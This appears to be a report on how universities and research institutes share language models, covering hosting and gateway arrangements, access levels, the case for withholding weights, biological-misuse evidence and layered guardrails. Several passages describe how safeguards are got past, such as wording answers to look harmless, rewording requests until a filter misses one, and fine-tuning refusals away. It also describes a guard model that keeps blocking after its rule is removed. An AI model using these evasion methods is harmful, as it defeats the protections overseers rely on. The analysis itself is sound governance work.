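# Controlled Access and Guardrails for Language Models Shared by Researchers

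## How research institutes share language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, called a token. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and computer code so that it can answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write software. Operators measure use, and often charge for it, by the token.

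A language model contains billions of numbers called weights. Each time the model predicts badly during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction a little better. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy can run it and change it. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. This takes much less computation than the original training. A hospital group, for example, might fine-tune a general model on several thousand pathology reports so that it learns the vocabulary. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, even if the training data stays secret. Others keep the weights on their own servers and charge for the model's answers.

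Most researchers use models through a chat window or an API (application programming interface) and never handle the weights. An API is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. A sociologist with 2,000 interview transcripts can write a short script that sends each one to a model's web address, along with a key that identifies her, and saves the returned summary. TULIP, the service at Delft University of Technology, works this way. According to TU Delft's *API Reference*, it has one address for chat and another for programming help, and accepts requests only from the university network and only with a key.

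Institutes share models largely because of the hardware. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025), which describes the service at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, reports that a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic), which a good workstation can supply. A model with 405 billion weights may need 800 gigabytes or more, spread over several machines. Few research groups can buy that much hardware, and fewer could use it fully. An institute therefore buys the hardware once, or signs one contract with a company, and lets its researchers share the model. Argonne's service ran on a 24-node cluster and handled 8.7 million requests from 76 people in about ten months.

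The company sets the terms of a private subscription, but an institute that shares language models with its researchers has to decide who gets an account, which models each account can use, and what the service should refuse. Guardrails are measures that limit what a model will do for a user, whether a developer trained them into the model or an operator added them around it.

### Three operating arrangements

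*Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day meeting in Delft on 16 March 2026 for people who run, fund or want shared language model services. It describes three arrangements, in which the institute runs open-weight models on its own machines, passes requests to commercial models through a gateway, or does both. A gateway is a server that sits between users and several models and can apply limits, filters and logging. The arrangements differ most in which decisions they leave to the institute.

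| | Local open-weight models | Gateway to commercial models | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | Any open-weight model that fits the hardware | Any model the companies sell | Both, often by user group |
| Changing the weights | Yes | No, beyond any fine-tuning the company sells | Local models only |
| Where prompts go | The institute's machines | Servers of the company or its cloud host | Depends on the routing rule |
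| Guardrails | The institute can add, loosen or remove them | The institute can add its own; those trained into the model stay | Differs from model to model |
| Retiring a model | The institute decides | The company decides | Differs from model to model |
| Main burden | Hardware, staff, maintenance | Contracts, budgets, privacy review | Sorting requests and agreeing the rules |

Local hosting can start with only a few GPUs. Nebula, at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, runs on two, and Ahmed and colleagues report a peak of around 35 simultaneous users. Researchers reach it through a web page or an API and, according to VU Amsterdam's *Nebula* page, can choose from more than 1,500 open models. TULIP runs on a single machine with three GPUs and is meant mainly for people who write their own scripts. SURF, the Dutch research and education network, is piloting a national service called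 AI Hub, which also works mainly through an API and can suspend a model when nobody is using it. sodascience's *APIs (institutional)*, a guide for Dutch researchers, explains that admission to the pilot depends on availability and on where the applicant works.

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany runs a language model service called Blablador for the Helmholtz Association of research centres. It began largely as one person's effort on consumer graphics cards. The team grew to four people, and the service now also uses supercomputers and cloud machines. Academic and industry users log in by different routes and have access to different models. Even so, Helmholtz Cloud's *BLABLADOR* page describes the service as good for experiments and not ready for production use.

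Institutes can also host large models locally. In September 2026 Eindhoven University of Technology opened five open-weight models to all its researchers. The largest, Kimi-K3, occupies 16 GPUs. According to TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike-1 provides SOTA sovereign LLMs access to all TU/e researchers* (2026), anyone can start on the lighter models by sending an email, while the two heaviest require a short project summary. Money seems to be the harder limit. The computing centre at Erlangen in Germany switched off most of its larger models on 22 June 2026 because nobody had paid for the hardware, as NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation* explains. An institute with full control of a model also has to cover its full cost, and it may have to answer for harm done with the model, a question the Delft participants left open.

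*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot with 300 users in the ICT school of Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences. A student logs in with a university account and sees only the models open to their groups, with the hosting region and a rough price beside each. Some models stay hidden until staff approve a request. If the chosen model runs only in the United States, the student must first tick a box for each risk. The gateway then checks the budget, forwards the prompt, and records who used which model and at what cost, without keeping the text.

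Before building its gateway, the Fontys team considered the alternatives. Subscriptions for all staff would have cost more and tied the school to one vendor. Running its own models would have taken GPUs and staff time away from teaching and given students less exposure to the leading commercial models they will use at work. Huijts and Suilen rated self-hosting and the gateway equally high on equity, control over data and teaching flexibility, so only feasibility separated them. They were rating their own design, though, and the tie on control over data looks generous to the gateway, because prompts to Anthropic's Claude left the European Union whichever boxes the student ticked.

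In practice, few institutes fit only one type. Fontys also routes sensitive work to models on its own hardware. Nebula includes a gateway that can forward requests to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so VU's assurance that no data leaves the campus can hold only for the models VU runs itself. GWDG, the computing centre at Göttingen, hosts open-weight models for other institutions and sells access to external ones under a separate contract. A client university can specify which models its students, employees and researchers may each use, and can cap spending on the external ones, according to GWDG's *Institutional Access to AI Services*.

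Institutes that combine open-weight and commercial models must also decide which models receive each prompt. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes an American system for scientific computing that sends each prompt first to open-weight models on research clouds and tries a commercial provider only when all of those have failed. An institution can change this order in one place, which is convenient but means that a single edit determines where every user's unpublished data may be sent.

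### Why institutes do this

The most striking number from Delft is one institution's count of about 3.5 million API calls a month from its own network to commercial AI providers. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign of heavy, unmanaged use. That seems right, but a few users can make many calls. At Argonne, 49 bulk jobs accounted for 4.6 million of the 8.7 million requests. At the Dutch institution, about 300 users as active as Argonne's average user would be enough to make all 3.5 million calls. The count shows that a lot of material goes out to companies, but not how many researchers send it or how much of it is research.

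Privacy was among the clearest reasons for bringing this traffic under the institute's control. Each new commercial provider requires a privacy officer to negotiate a contract, assess how the company processes data and then monitor compliance, and participants complained repeatedly about the workload. Argonne's staff also cite sensitive datasets that no outside company may receive, and others that are petabytes in size and would be impractical to move.

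At Fontys, the push came from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant included in the school's existing Office licences. In December 2024, SURF advised Dutch institutions against using it because of opaque data collection and other privacy problems. SURF lowered its risk rating to medium in September 2025, but by then Huijts and Suilen had concluded that a university needs its own way of judging such tools. They had also seen students with paid subscriptions gain an advantage over classmates using the free versions, while lecturers paid for subscriptions with personal credit cards.

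A company can also change or withdraw a commercial model halfway through a research project, and the experiments may then need repeating. An institute that holds a model's weights can keep the old version running for as long as it is willing to dedicate hardware to it. This matters more to researchers than to people who only use a model to edit emails. Participants also wanted a say over the guardrails, and some worried about export controls and technology with both civilian and military uses.

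Relying wholly on commercial APIs could become expensive for a large university, which has no control over the prices. But electricity is expensive in the Netherlands, and one participant worried that a local machine that sits idle much of the day may cost more than buying tokens. The group did not think universities should try to match the leading companies. For much academic work, several participants would accept a model six months behind the best if it was cheaper or easier to govern.

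All of this is testimony from practitioners. Ahmed and colleagues describe their findings as observations from practice that are not statistically representative. They count more than 80 participants, while the organisers' own report, 4TU's *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting*, gives 100 registrations and 70 people in the room. Who attended matters more than how many, because people who spend a day discussing how to host language models mostly run such a service or would like to. The reasons in favour therefore probably got more weight than a random sample of universities would give them. The workshop is good evidence of what these services look like and what troubles their operators, but not of how common the arrangements are.

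### Three aims and one setting

An institute that shares a model usually wants safe use, equitable access and research openness. Safe use means that the service does not help anyone cause serious harm and does not expose the data people put into it. Equitable access means that researchers with comparable needs can use comparable models, whatever their budget, department or employer. Research openness means that others can inspect, repeat and build on work done with the model.

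Suppose a university runs one shared model for everybody, and its operator puts a classifier filter in front of it. The filter is a separate program that scores each request for risk and blocks those above a threshold, and the operator sets it to block anything about altering a virus. This setting works well for a first-year biology course with 300 students whom nobody supervises closely. The students can't easily use their accounts to get laboratory steps for a dangerous pathogen, and the course loses almost nothing.

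A virology group on the same service studies which mutations help influenza escape a vaccine. This is dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help someone who wants to do harm, and the filter blocks much of it. The group uses its large grant to buy a commercial subscription and continues its work. A smaller group with the same problem stops because it has no such grant, so the safety setting has made access depend on money.

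The third user is a researcher who measures how often models refuse dangerous requests. The filter catches her test questions before they reach the model, so her refusal rate mostly measures the filter. A colleague elsewhere who downloads the same weights and repeats the experiment gets a different number, and neither can tell why unless the university publishes its settings. The operator could loosen the filter for everyone, which would help both researchers but also loosen it for 300 students. Or the operator could exempt the two projects, but then someone has to decide who qualifies and how to check.

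The University of Amsterdam runs a chat service with adjustable filters. It turns off the hateful-language filter for what users type, so that historians and linguists can paste in sources full of slurs, and sets it to the strictest level for what the model writes. These settings suit a seminar on propaganda, but a researcher who wants the model to generate hateful examples for training a detection program would have to use another service.

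Besides filters, operators can change which model a name refers to. In March 2026 TULIP replaced the technical model names it showed users with simple ones such as "chat" and "code". TU Delft's *Changelog* (2026) records that in June the operators replaced the models behind both names and left the addresses unchanged. A student's script from April still worked in July without edits. A researcher who ran the same script in both months had used two different models, and would know this only if she had checked which model the name referred to on each date.

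## Levels of access, and when to withhold a model's weights

A researcher who uses TULIP through its API sees little more than the model's answers. With deeper access, she could train her own variant of the model, study its internal calculations or take a copy. Each of these changes what the operator can prevent, and the operator loses nearly all control once she has a copy.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 set off a public argument about how much of a model to share. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing, published increasingly large versions over the following months, and released the full one that November. Its successor, GPT-3, stayed on OpenAI's servers, and outsiders used it through an API. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses GPT-3 as its main example of structured access, which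 means letting people use and study a model only through an interaction that the developer controls. The controls, which may be technical or bureaucratic, are meant to prevent harmful use, whether intended or not, and to stop users from getting around them by changing or copying the model.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, set out a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and APIs to downloadable weights and full openness. The levels below are the ones an institute's researchers are most likely to come across or ask for.

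| Level | What a researcher can do | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Try prompts by hand | Filter, log, swap the model, close the account |
| API | Run thousands of prompts by script, sometimes with the probabilities behind each answer | All of that, and cap the volume |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a private variant on her own examples | Screen the examples, test the variant, delete it |
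| Remote inspection | Study or alter the model's internal calculations | Check the code she sends and the results she gets |
| Downloadable weights | Anything her hardware allows, for as long as she likes | Set licence terms |
| Weights, data and code | Rebuild the model and trace its behaviour to its training | Set licence terms |

An API often gives researchers numbers that a chat window doesn't show. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score (a logit) for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model favours one of two job applicants. A single API request may show a 60 to 40 split, whereas a chat window would show her only one name, and she would have to repeat the question many times to estimate the split. Some APIs also let her set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At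 zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

A researcher can fine-tune a model through an API by uploading examples, which the operator uses to train the model on its own machines. She then sends prompts to the changed model but never receives its weights. Fine-tuning can remove guardrails, even by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training with changes that looked harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage. An operator that hosts the changed model can at least keep testing it and switch it off.

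Remote inspection goes further by letting a researcher look inside the model. The researcher can look at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular prompt, or at gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to improve a given answer. Shevlane compares this to research on health records that the data holder won't release, where the researcher sends in code and the holder runs it and returns only the results. He left open how much of a model's inner workings a developer can show before an attacker could use the results to copy the model.

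Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out that worry in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drawing on workshops with AI companies, outside evaluators and security specialists in a project that Google supported. The security risks they list from outside testing include theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from what testers can see, stolen login details, and access that nobody remembers to end. They call access to answers alone "black-box", limited access to logits or activations "grey-box", and access to weights, architecture, training data and development documents "white-box".

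When a model's weights are downloadable, researchers don't need to ask anyone for access. A licence may still forbid some uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce it. They point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. Many open-weight models come without their training data or full code, so a researcher can't rebuild them or check whether the training data included her test questions.

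The levels can't be strictly ranked from least to most open. A developer could fully describe its training data but withhold the weights, or release the weights and describe nothing. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, therefore split the decision into what the developer shares, what people may do with it, and which people get access. They warn that describing access as a spectrum suggests usefulness rises evenly with openness, which nobody has shown.

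An institute that runs open-weight models itself can offer several levels of access from one machine, such as a chat window for first-year students and activations for a group that studies how models work. For a commercial model behind a gateway, it can offer no deeper access than the company sells.

### What different kinds of research need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked which of these levels safety researchers use. They counted the kinds of access that published papers relied on, then interviewed AI researchers about what they needed and what they had given up.

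Research that measures what a model can do mostly requires sending prompts and reading answers, preferably after some fine-tuning, so an API is enough for much of it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, often requires inspecting and changing the model's internals. For example, a researcher who suspects that certain activations make the model refuse a request has to suppress them and see whether the model still refuses, which she can't do through ordinary prompts.

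Some of the researchers interviewed had also dropped plans to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, because they couldn't get suitable access to one. Others had results they couldn't explain because the developer hadn't disclosed the model's size, architecture or training. The count of published papers probably understates this problem, since people publish the work that their access allowed. The many published experiments with prompts partly reflect the kind of access companies were selling in 2023.

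Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a research API for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would show which model is answering and how the developer trained it, return logits, allow fine-tuning, and keep old versions running after new ones come out. It would also offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers can study the effect of that difference. An institute could easily provide several of these features. For example, if TULIP had kept its old "chat" model at a second address in June, a researcher halfway through an experiment could have finished it on the same model.

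### The argument for withholding weights

The case for keeping weights back has four premises:

1. The model would help people do serious harm that they could not do with existing models and sources. This is its marginal risk.
2. Controls on a hosted model reduce that risk.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. The research that withholding prevents is worth less than the harm it avoids.

The argument depends on all of them, and each must be shown for a particular model. It can't show that open weights are too dangerous in general, because open models vary too much. Even the ten most popular text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, differed in size by a factor of about 400 when Özcan and colleagues looked in July 2025.

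### How much models help with dangerous biology

Biological weapons are the usual test case for marginal risk, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The evidence from desk-based tasks differs considerably from the evidence from laboratory work.

Models help a lot with desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people without biological training difficult questions and let some of them use language models. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they sometimes overruled a correct answer or failed to ask for one.

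It is less clear how much models help novices handle cells and liquids. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. Their best estimate is that access to models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered the novices, made no difference, or more than doubled their success. The models tested are now well over a year old.

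Experts may matter more than novices, because they start closer to being able to cause a biological catastrophe and are probably the first people whom a model could help to succeed. In a trial that Anthropic described in its 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The evidence still has an important gap, because there seems to be no published trial of experts using models in a real laboratory.

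A trial meant to inform a decision about releasing weights should use the model without its guardrails, because a person who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals. Results from guarded models may understate how much a release would help an attacker. When Mouton and colleagues tested attack planning for the RAND Corporation in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), participants used public models, and the models' refusals slowed them down.

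Developers have started to act before the evidence is settled. According to *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the model's safety document, OpenAI is for the first time treating an Instant model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and has added safeguards accordingly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), a Google DeepMind vice president said the company's models had not reached the critical level, and that it would not launch a model at that level without suitable protections. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the labels don't show which company's model is more dangerous.

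The first premise has become plausible for the most capable models. It was much weaker when the RAND trial found no clear benefit from models. The evidence for it still comes mainly from written plans and test questions, and laboratory work remains a real obstacle for beginners.

### When a comparable open model already exists

Defenders of open release reply that the weights of similar models are already on the internet. Withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can download others that answer virology questions equally well. This is a good reply when the models really are comparable, as is the case for most models a university might publish.

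But somebody has to check the comparison on the dangerous task itself. A high overall benchmark score doesn't show that a model can help a novice grow a virus. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed no biological or chemical evaluation for DeepSeek R1, then one of the best-known open-weight models, though it listed them for the leading models from Anthropic and Google. A developer who cited R1 as proof that its own release added no risk would have been comparing its model with one whose biological and chemical capabilities were unknown.

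Small marginal risks can also accumulate. Suppose each new release helps an attacker 5 per cent more than the best model already public. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after fifteen releases the help has doubled. Marginal risk is still the right measure for one decision, but a series of such decisions can lead to a total risk that nobody would have approved at the start. Özcan and colleagues make the related complaint that a lack of common standards lets one company freely publish what another has judged too dangerous.

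The reply fails for the best closed models, since open-weight models trail them by some months. Withholding the weights of such a model delays the spread of its capabilities. Bucknall and Trager count this as a benefit of gated release, because it gives governments and the public longer to prepare. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it, for instance to improve the screening of DNA orders.

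An institute deciding whether to publish a fine-tuned open-weight model faces a smaller version of the question, and the relevant comparison is with the original model. Publishing a version fine-tuned on medieval charters adds essentially nothing to biological risk, but publishing one fine-tuned on years of unpublished virology protocols might.

Hosting a model can also add some risk when its weights are already public. Few individuals could afford the hardware that Kimi-K3 needs, so an unfiltered account at Eindhoven would let someone use a model that they could otherwise only download. The added risk is smaller if that person can rent the model elsewhere without filters.

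### What hosting prevents

A developer that keeps the weights can refuse requests, watch for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Shevlane adds that the developer can also restrict the model for all users if unexpected harm appears. He relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that by the time people understand what a technology does, it is often too late to change it.

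These controls can fail. Kembery and colleagues wrote in 2024 that users could get around the guardrails of most leading models using only text, a practice known as jailbreaking. Hosting a model still makes misuse harder than releasing its weights. An attacker has to get past the guardrails of a hosted model with each request, the operator may notice, and a trick that works today may fail next week. An attacker with the weights on his own machine needs to remove the guardrails only once, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so by fine-tuning as minimal.

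So the second premise holds, but hosting reduces risk through monitoring only if someone monitors how the model is used, which universities may find uncomfortable. The Fontys gateway keeps no text, which protects students' privacy, but staff reviewing its records could see, for example, that a student had sent 400 requests to a model and not whether any of them concerned nerve agents. A filter can still act on each prompt as it passes through, but nobody can search earlier prompts for a pattern.

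### Releases that nobody can take back

The third premise is the strongest. Once people have copied a set of weights, the developer can't recall the copies, update them, or learn who is using them. Kembery and colleagues add that a release in one country creates a risk in every other country for as long as the files exist.

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta had checked its applicants, but each received a complete copy, so any one of them could leak it. Approving who can download the weights is therefore a much weaker control than keeping them on a server and letting researchers use the model there.

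The permanence of release matters when a developer is unsure whether a model could cause serious harm, because the developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall a published one, as the staged release of GPT-2 illustrates. Permanence alone is no reason to withhold a model, since releasing a harmless one is permanent too. Delay also has a permanent downside, because the lost time can't be recovered. Kembery and colleagues suggest that the present may be a critical period for safety research, while models are still fairly safe to study.

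Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon shows how short a delay can be. On 30 September 2026 the company announced its most powerful model and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government. Google's stated fear was hacking, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, and the company also said it had designed Argon to refuse help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust.

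That took thirteen days. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans could use the model in the Gemini app and in Search. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, covers jailbreak testing, monitoring after launch and action against accounts.

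Google kept Argon's weights throughout, so the delay applied only to hosted access, and Google could have reversed the wider release if it went badly. For most scientists, the drawback was a two-week wait. The benefit depends on what defenders did with their head start. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies, so that they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. Early access makes sense for software, where a repair can take hours, but it would do far less against a biological threat, because nobody can protect a whole population in two weeks.

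Researchers who rely on hosted access can also lose it. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which were already public.

### The research given up

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has measured either side of it well. Özcan and colleagues looked for studies of the economic value of open-weight models and found few that measured it directly. They rely instead on estimates for related things, such as one that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. That estimate is little help to a developer deciding whether to publish one more set of weights.

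Withholding weights affects some researchers more than others. A linguist who works on a language with few written texts may need to fine-tune a model before it is useful to her, and Kembery and colleagues warn that limits on fine-tuning could most harm speakers of such languages. Interpretability researchers lose more than evaluators do because they need access to the model's internals. But many academics can manage with an open-weight model some months behind the best, as several participants at the Delft meeting said they would.

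Researchers who study behaviour that only the strongest models show have no substitute for those models. They need deep access to a closed model, but they don't need its weights to be released publicly. Remote inspection would serve many of them while the developer keeps the weights. A developer that withholds weights and offers only a chat window and a basic API weakens its case for withholding them, because it gives up research that it could have had at much lower risk than a public release.

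The argument supports temporarily withholding the weights of the few most capable models, provided the developer gives outside researchers access to the internals by other means. It gives a university little reason to withhold an ordinary fine-tuned model over misuse concerns, though a university is much more likely to have a different reason for withholding one.

### Models that may reproduce private records

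If a hospital group fine-tunes a model on pathology reports to teach it the vocabulary, the model may also memorise unusual passages that appear several times, because that may be the easiest way to predict the next token. Somebody who later types the opening words of a report could get back the rest, including a patient's name if nobody removed it. Even without a name, a rare disease and a date may be enough to identify someone.

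The availability of comparable open medical models does not justify releasing this one, because none of them contains these patients' reports. Withholding the weights is justified even without a risk of catastrophe. The patients, or the hospital on their behalf, agreed to let certain people see the records for certain purposes, and publishing the weights might reveal parts of those records to everyone else.

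Hosting protects less well against the extraction of patient records than against misuse in biology. A filter can catch names and hospital numbers in the model's answers, and a limit on requests slows down anyone trying to extract records. But that person uses the same API as everyone else, and many of the prompts look innocent. The developer has to deal with most of the problem before training, by removing identifying details and duplicate passages from the data. It can then try to extract records itself. Extracting one shows that the model can leak them, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that other methods would work.

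The rules for general-purpose models trained on recordings of brain activity are still unsettled. Developers often combine hospital and research datasets, some of them decades old, with recordings from commercial headbands. Each source came with its own expectations about use, and people recorded in a clinic in the 1990s are very unlikely to have agreed to a model that others could adapt for any purpose. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) argue for thinking in terms of stewardship and dignity more than ownership and copyright. That attitude is sensible, but it doesn't tell a developer whose terms apply to a model built from twenty datasets. A cautious developer would apply the strictest terms among them.

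A simpler approach for models built from a single source is to distribute them under the same kind of access as their training data. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began doing this in 2023 with Clinical-T5, a group of language models trained on hospital notes. Applicants must prove who they are, complete training in research ethics and sign a data use agreement before downloading the weights. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health similarly restricted the sharing and retention of generative models trained on the human genomic data it keeps under controlled access.

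This is the same kind of approved download list that failed for LLaMA, but it is easier to defend here because people who qualify for Clinical-T5 can also get the notes it was trained on. A careless recipient could already leak something worse than the model. The researchers who most need the weights can download them and run any experiment on their own machines. The arrangement works less well for a hospital whose records no outsider may see. No outside group is already entitled to the data, so the hospital would have to host the model itself or keep it for its own staff.

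## How guardrails work and why they make mistakes

A hospital that hosts its own model has to supply most of the guardrails itself, whereas paid access to a commercial model includes most of them. Either way, a request normally passes through several layers of guardrails, because each layer lets some harmful requests through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth".

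### The path of one request

Suppose a virologist uploads a paper on influenza to her university's chat service and asks which mutations in the paper would help the virus escape a vaccine.

A classifier filter often checks her request first. On the Claude Fable models, Anthropic's strongest on general sale, the filters cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The attached paper could therefore trigger a block on its own. If a request is blocked, a weaker model, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology, usually answers instead, and she gets a notice. Researchers who use the API have to set up this switch themselves. Otherwise, a blocked request returns an apparently successful reply with a stop reason in place of an answer, and a researcher who doesn't check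 for it may later find gaps in her data.

If the request passes, the service adds a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for the model. The operator might tell the model to explain published virology but give no protocols for growing viruses. Operators can change a system prompt in minutes, but the model doesn't always follow it. Ahmed and colleagues report that Blablador and Nebula build system prompts into their chat pages and leave the API more open. A rule that exists only in the chat prompt doesn't apply to a virologist who uses the API through a script.

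The model may still decline to answer, because developers train models on examples of requests to refuse. This trained refusal is part of the weights, so the operator can't simply switch it off, although fine-tuning may weaken it.

Another filter can score the answer while the model is producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved this layer. The older filter scored answers without the question, and testers got past it by having the model word dangerous answers so that they looked harmless on their own. The new filter scored the question and answer together. Testers found 2 serious ways around it in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is about half the rate, though the new figure is based on only 2 cases.

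The new filter also cost about 50 per cent more to run, so Anthropic put a cheap check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier rather than refusing them itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. An institute that holds a model's weights could build a probe too, but a gateway to a commercial model can't use one because it has no access to the activations.

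All these layers deal with one conversation at a time, but some misuse is visible only across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords one request hundreds of times until some variation gets through. If a filter has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each variation, at least one in ten attempts will get through about 65 per cent of the time. Developers therefore also monitor accounts over time.

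Account monitoring can affect an entire university. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if such requests continue for a set period, usually seven days. If a university's gateway sends all requests under one account, one persistent student could cause everyone to lose access. OpenAI recommends sending a scrambled identifier for each user so that it can block one person. It also says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a virologist blocked by mistake could stay blocked.

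The last layer is human review of flagged activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that, for organisations that send identifiers, the company will conduct human review and issue warnings before suspending a user of its cybersecurity models. It also says that users can appeal and that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

| Layer | Institute hosts an open-weight model | Institute buys access through an API |
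|---|---|---|
| Filter on the request | Institute chooses one, or none | Developer sets it; institute can add another |
| System prompt | Institute writes it | Institute writes it |
| Trained refusal | Developer trains it; institute can alter it by fine-tuning | Developer |
| Filter on the answer | Institute chooses one, or none | Developer sets it; institute can add another |
| Monitoring of accounts | Institute, if it keeps records | Developer; institute can also keep records |
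| Human review | Institute's staff | Developer's staff, or the institute's under some newer arrangements |

An institute that buys access can therefore make a model stricter, but it needs the developer's agreement to make it more permissive.

Adding layers helps less than one might expect because the layers tend to miss the same requests. Two layers that each miss one in ten harmful requests would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that filters are weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer, because both the filters and the model respond to how bluntly a user words a request.

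### Filters that an institute can configure

An institute that hosts its own model can also download a filter. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source filter that is itself a small language model. It computes scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and converts them into a probability that the text is unsafe. The filter blocks the text if that probability reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. If the virologist's question gets a probability of 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 blocks it and a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

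The operator can send a different threshold and list of forbidden categories with each request, so it is technically easy to treat groups of users differently. Qwen3Guard, a widely used alternative, has only a strict mode and a loose mode. Wang and Li report that their filter is slightly more accurate than competing filters on English prompts, but they were testing their own product.

Other filters accept a policy written in ordinary language. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested several, including gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and NeMo Guardrails. A university could use one with a policy that allows questions about published virology but prohibits instructions for growing certain pathogens.

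The filter may not follow such a policy closely. In *LPG* (2026), researchers took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specially as a guard, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. An ordinary model half its size did so in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it could reason first. The specialised guard had apparently learned a general idea of what is harmful and kept applying it. If a university deletes its rule against virology, the filter may therefore keep blocking virologists.

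Guardrails make more mistakes when policies are complicated. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that configurable guards were competitive on its simplest policies, but their performance fell sharply when rules depended on one another or used unfamiliar categories. An institute would do better with a few independent rules, tested on requests from its own researchers.

The kind of mistake a filter tends to make also depends on the product. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2, raised false alarms much more often than they missed harmful text, while others did the reverse. A university that switches filters could therefore change which researchers get refusals, even if its policy stays the same.

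### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

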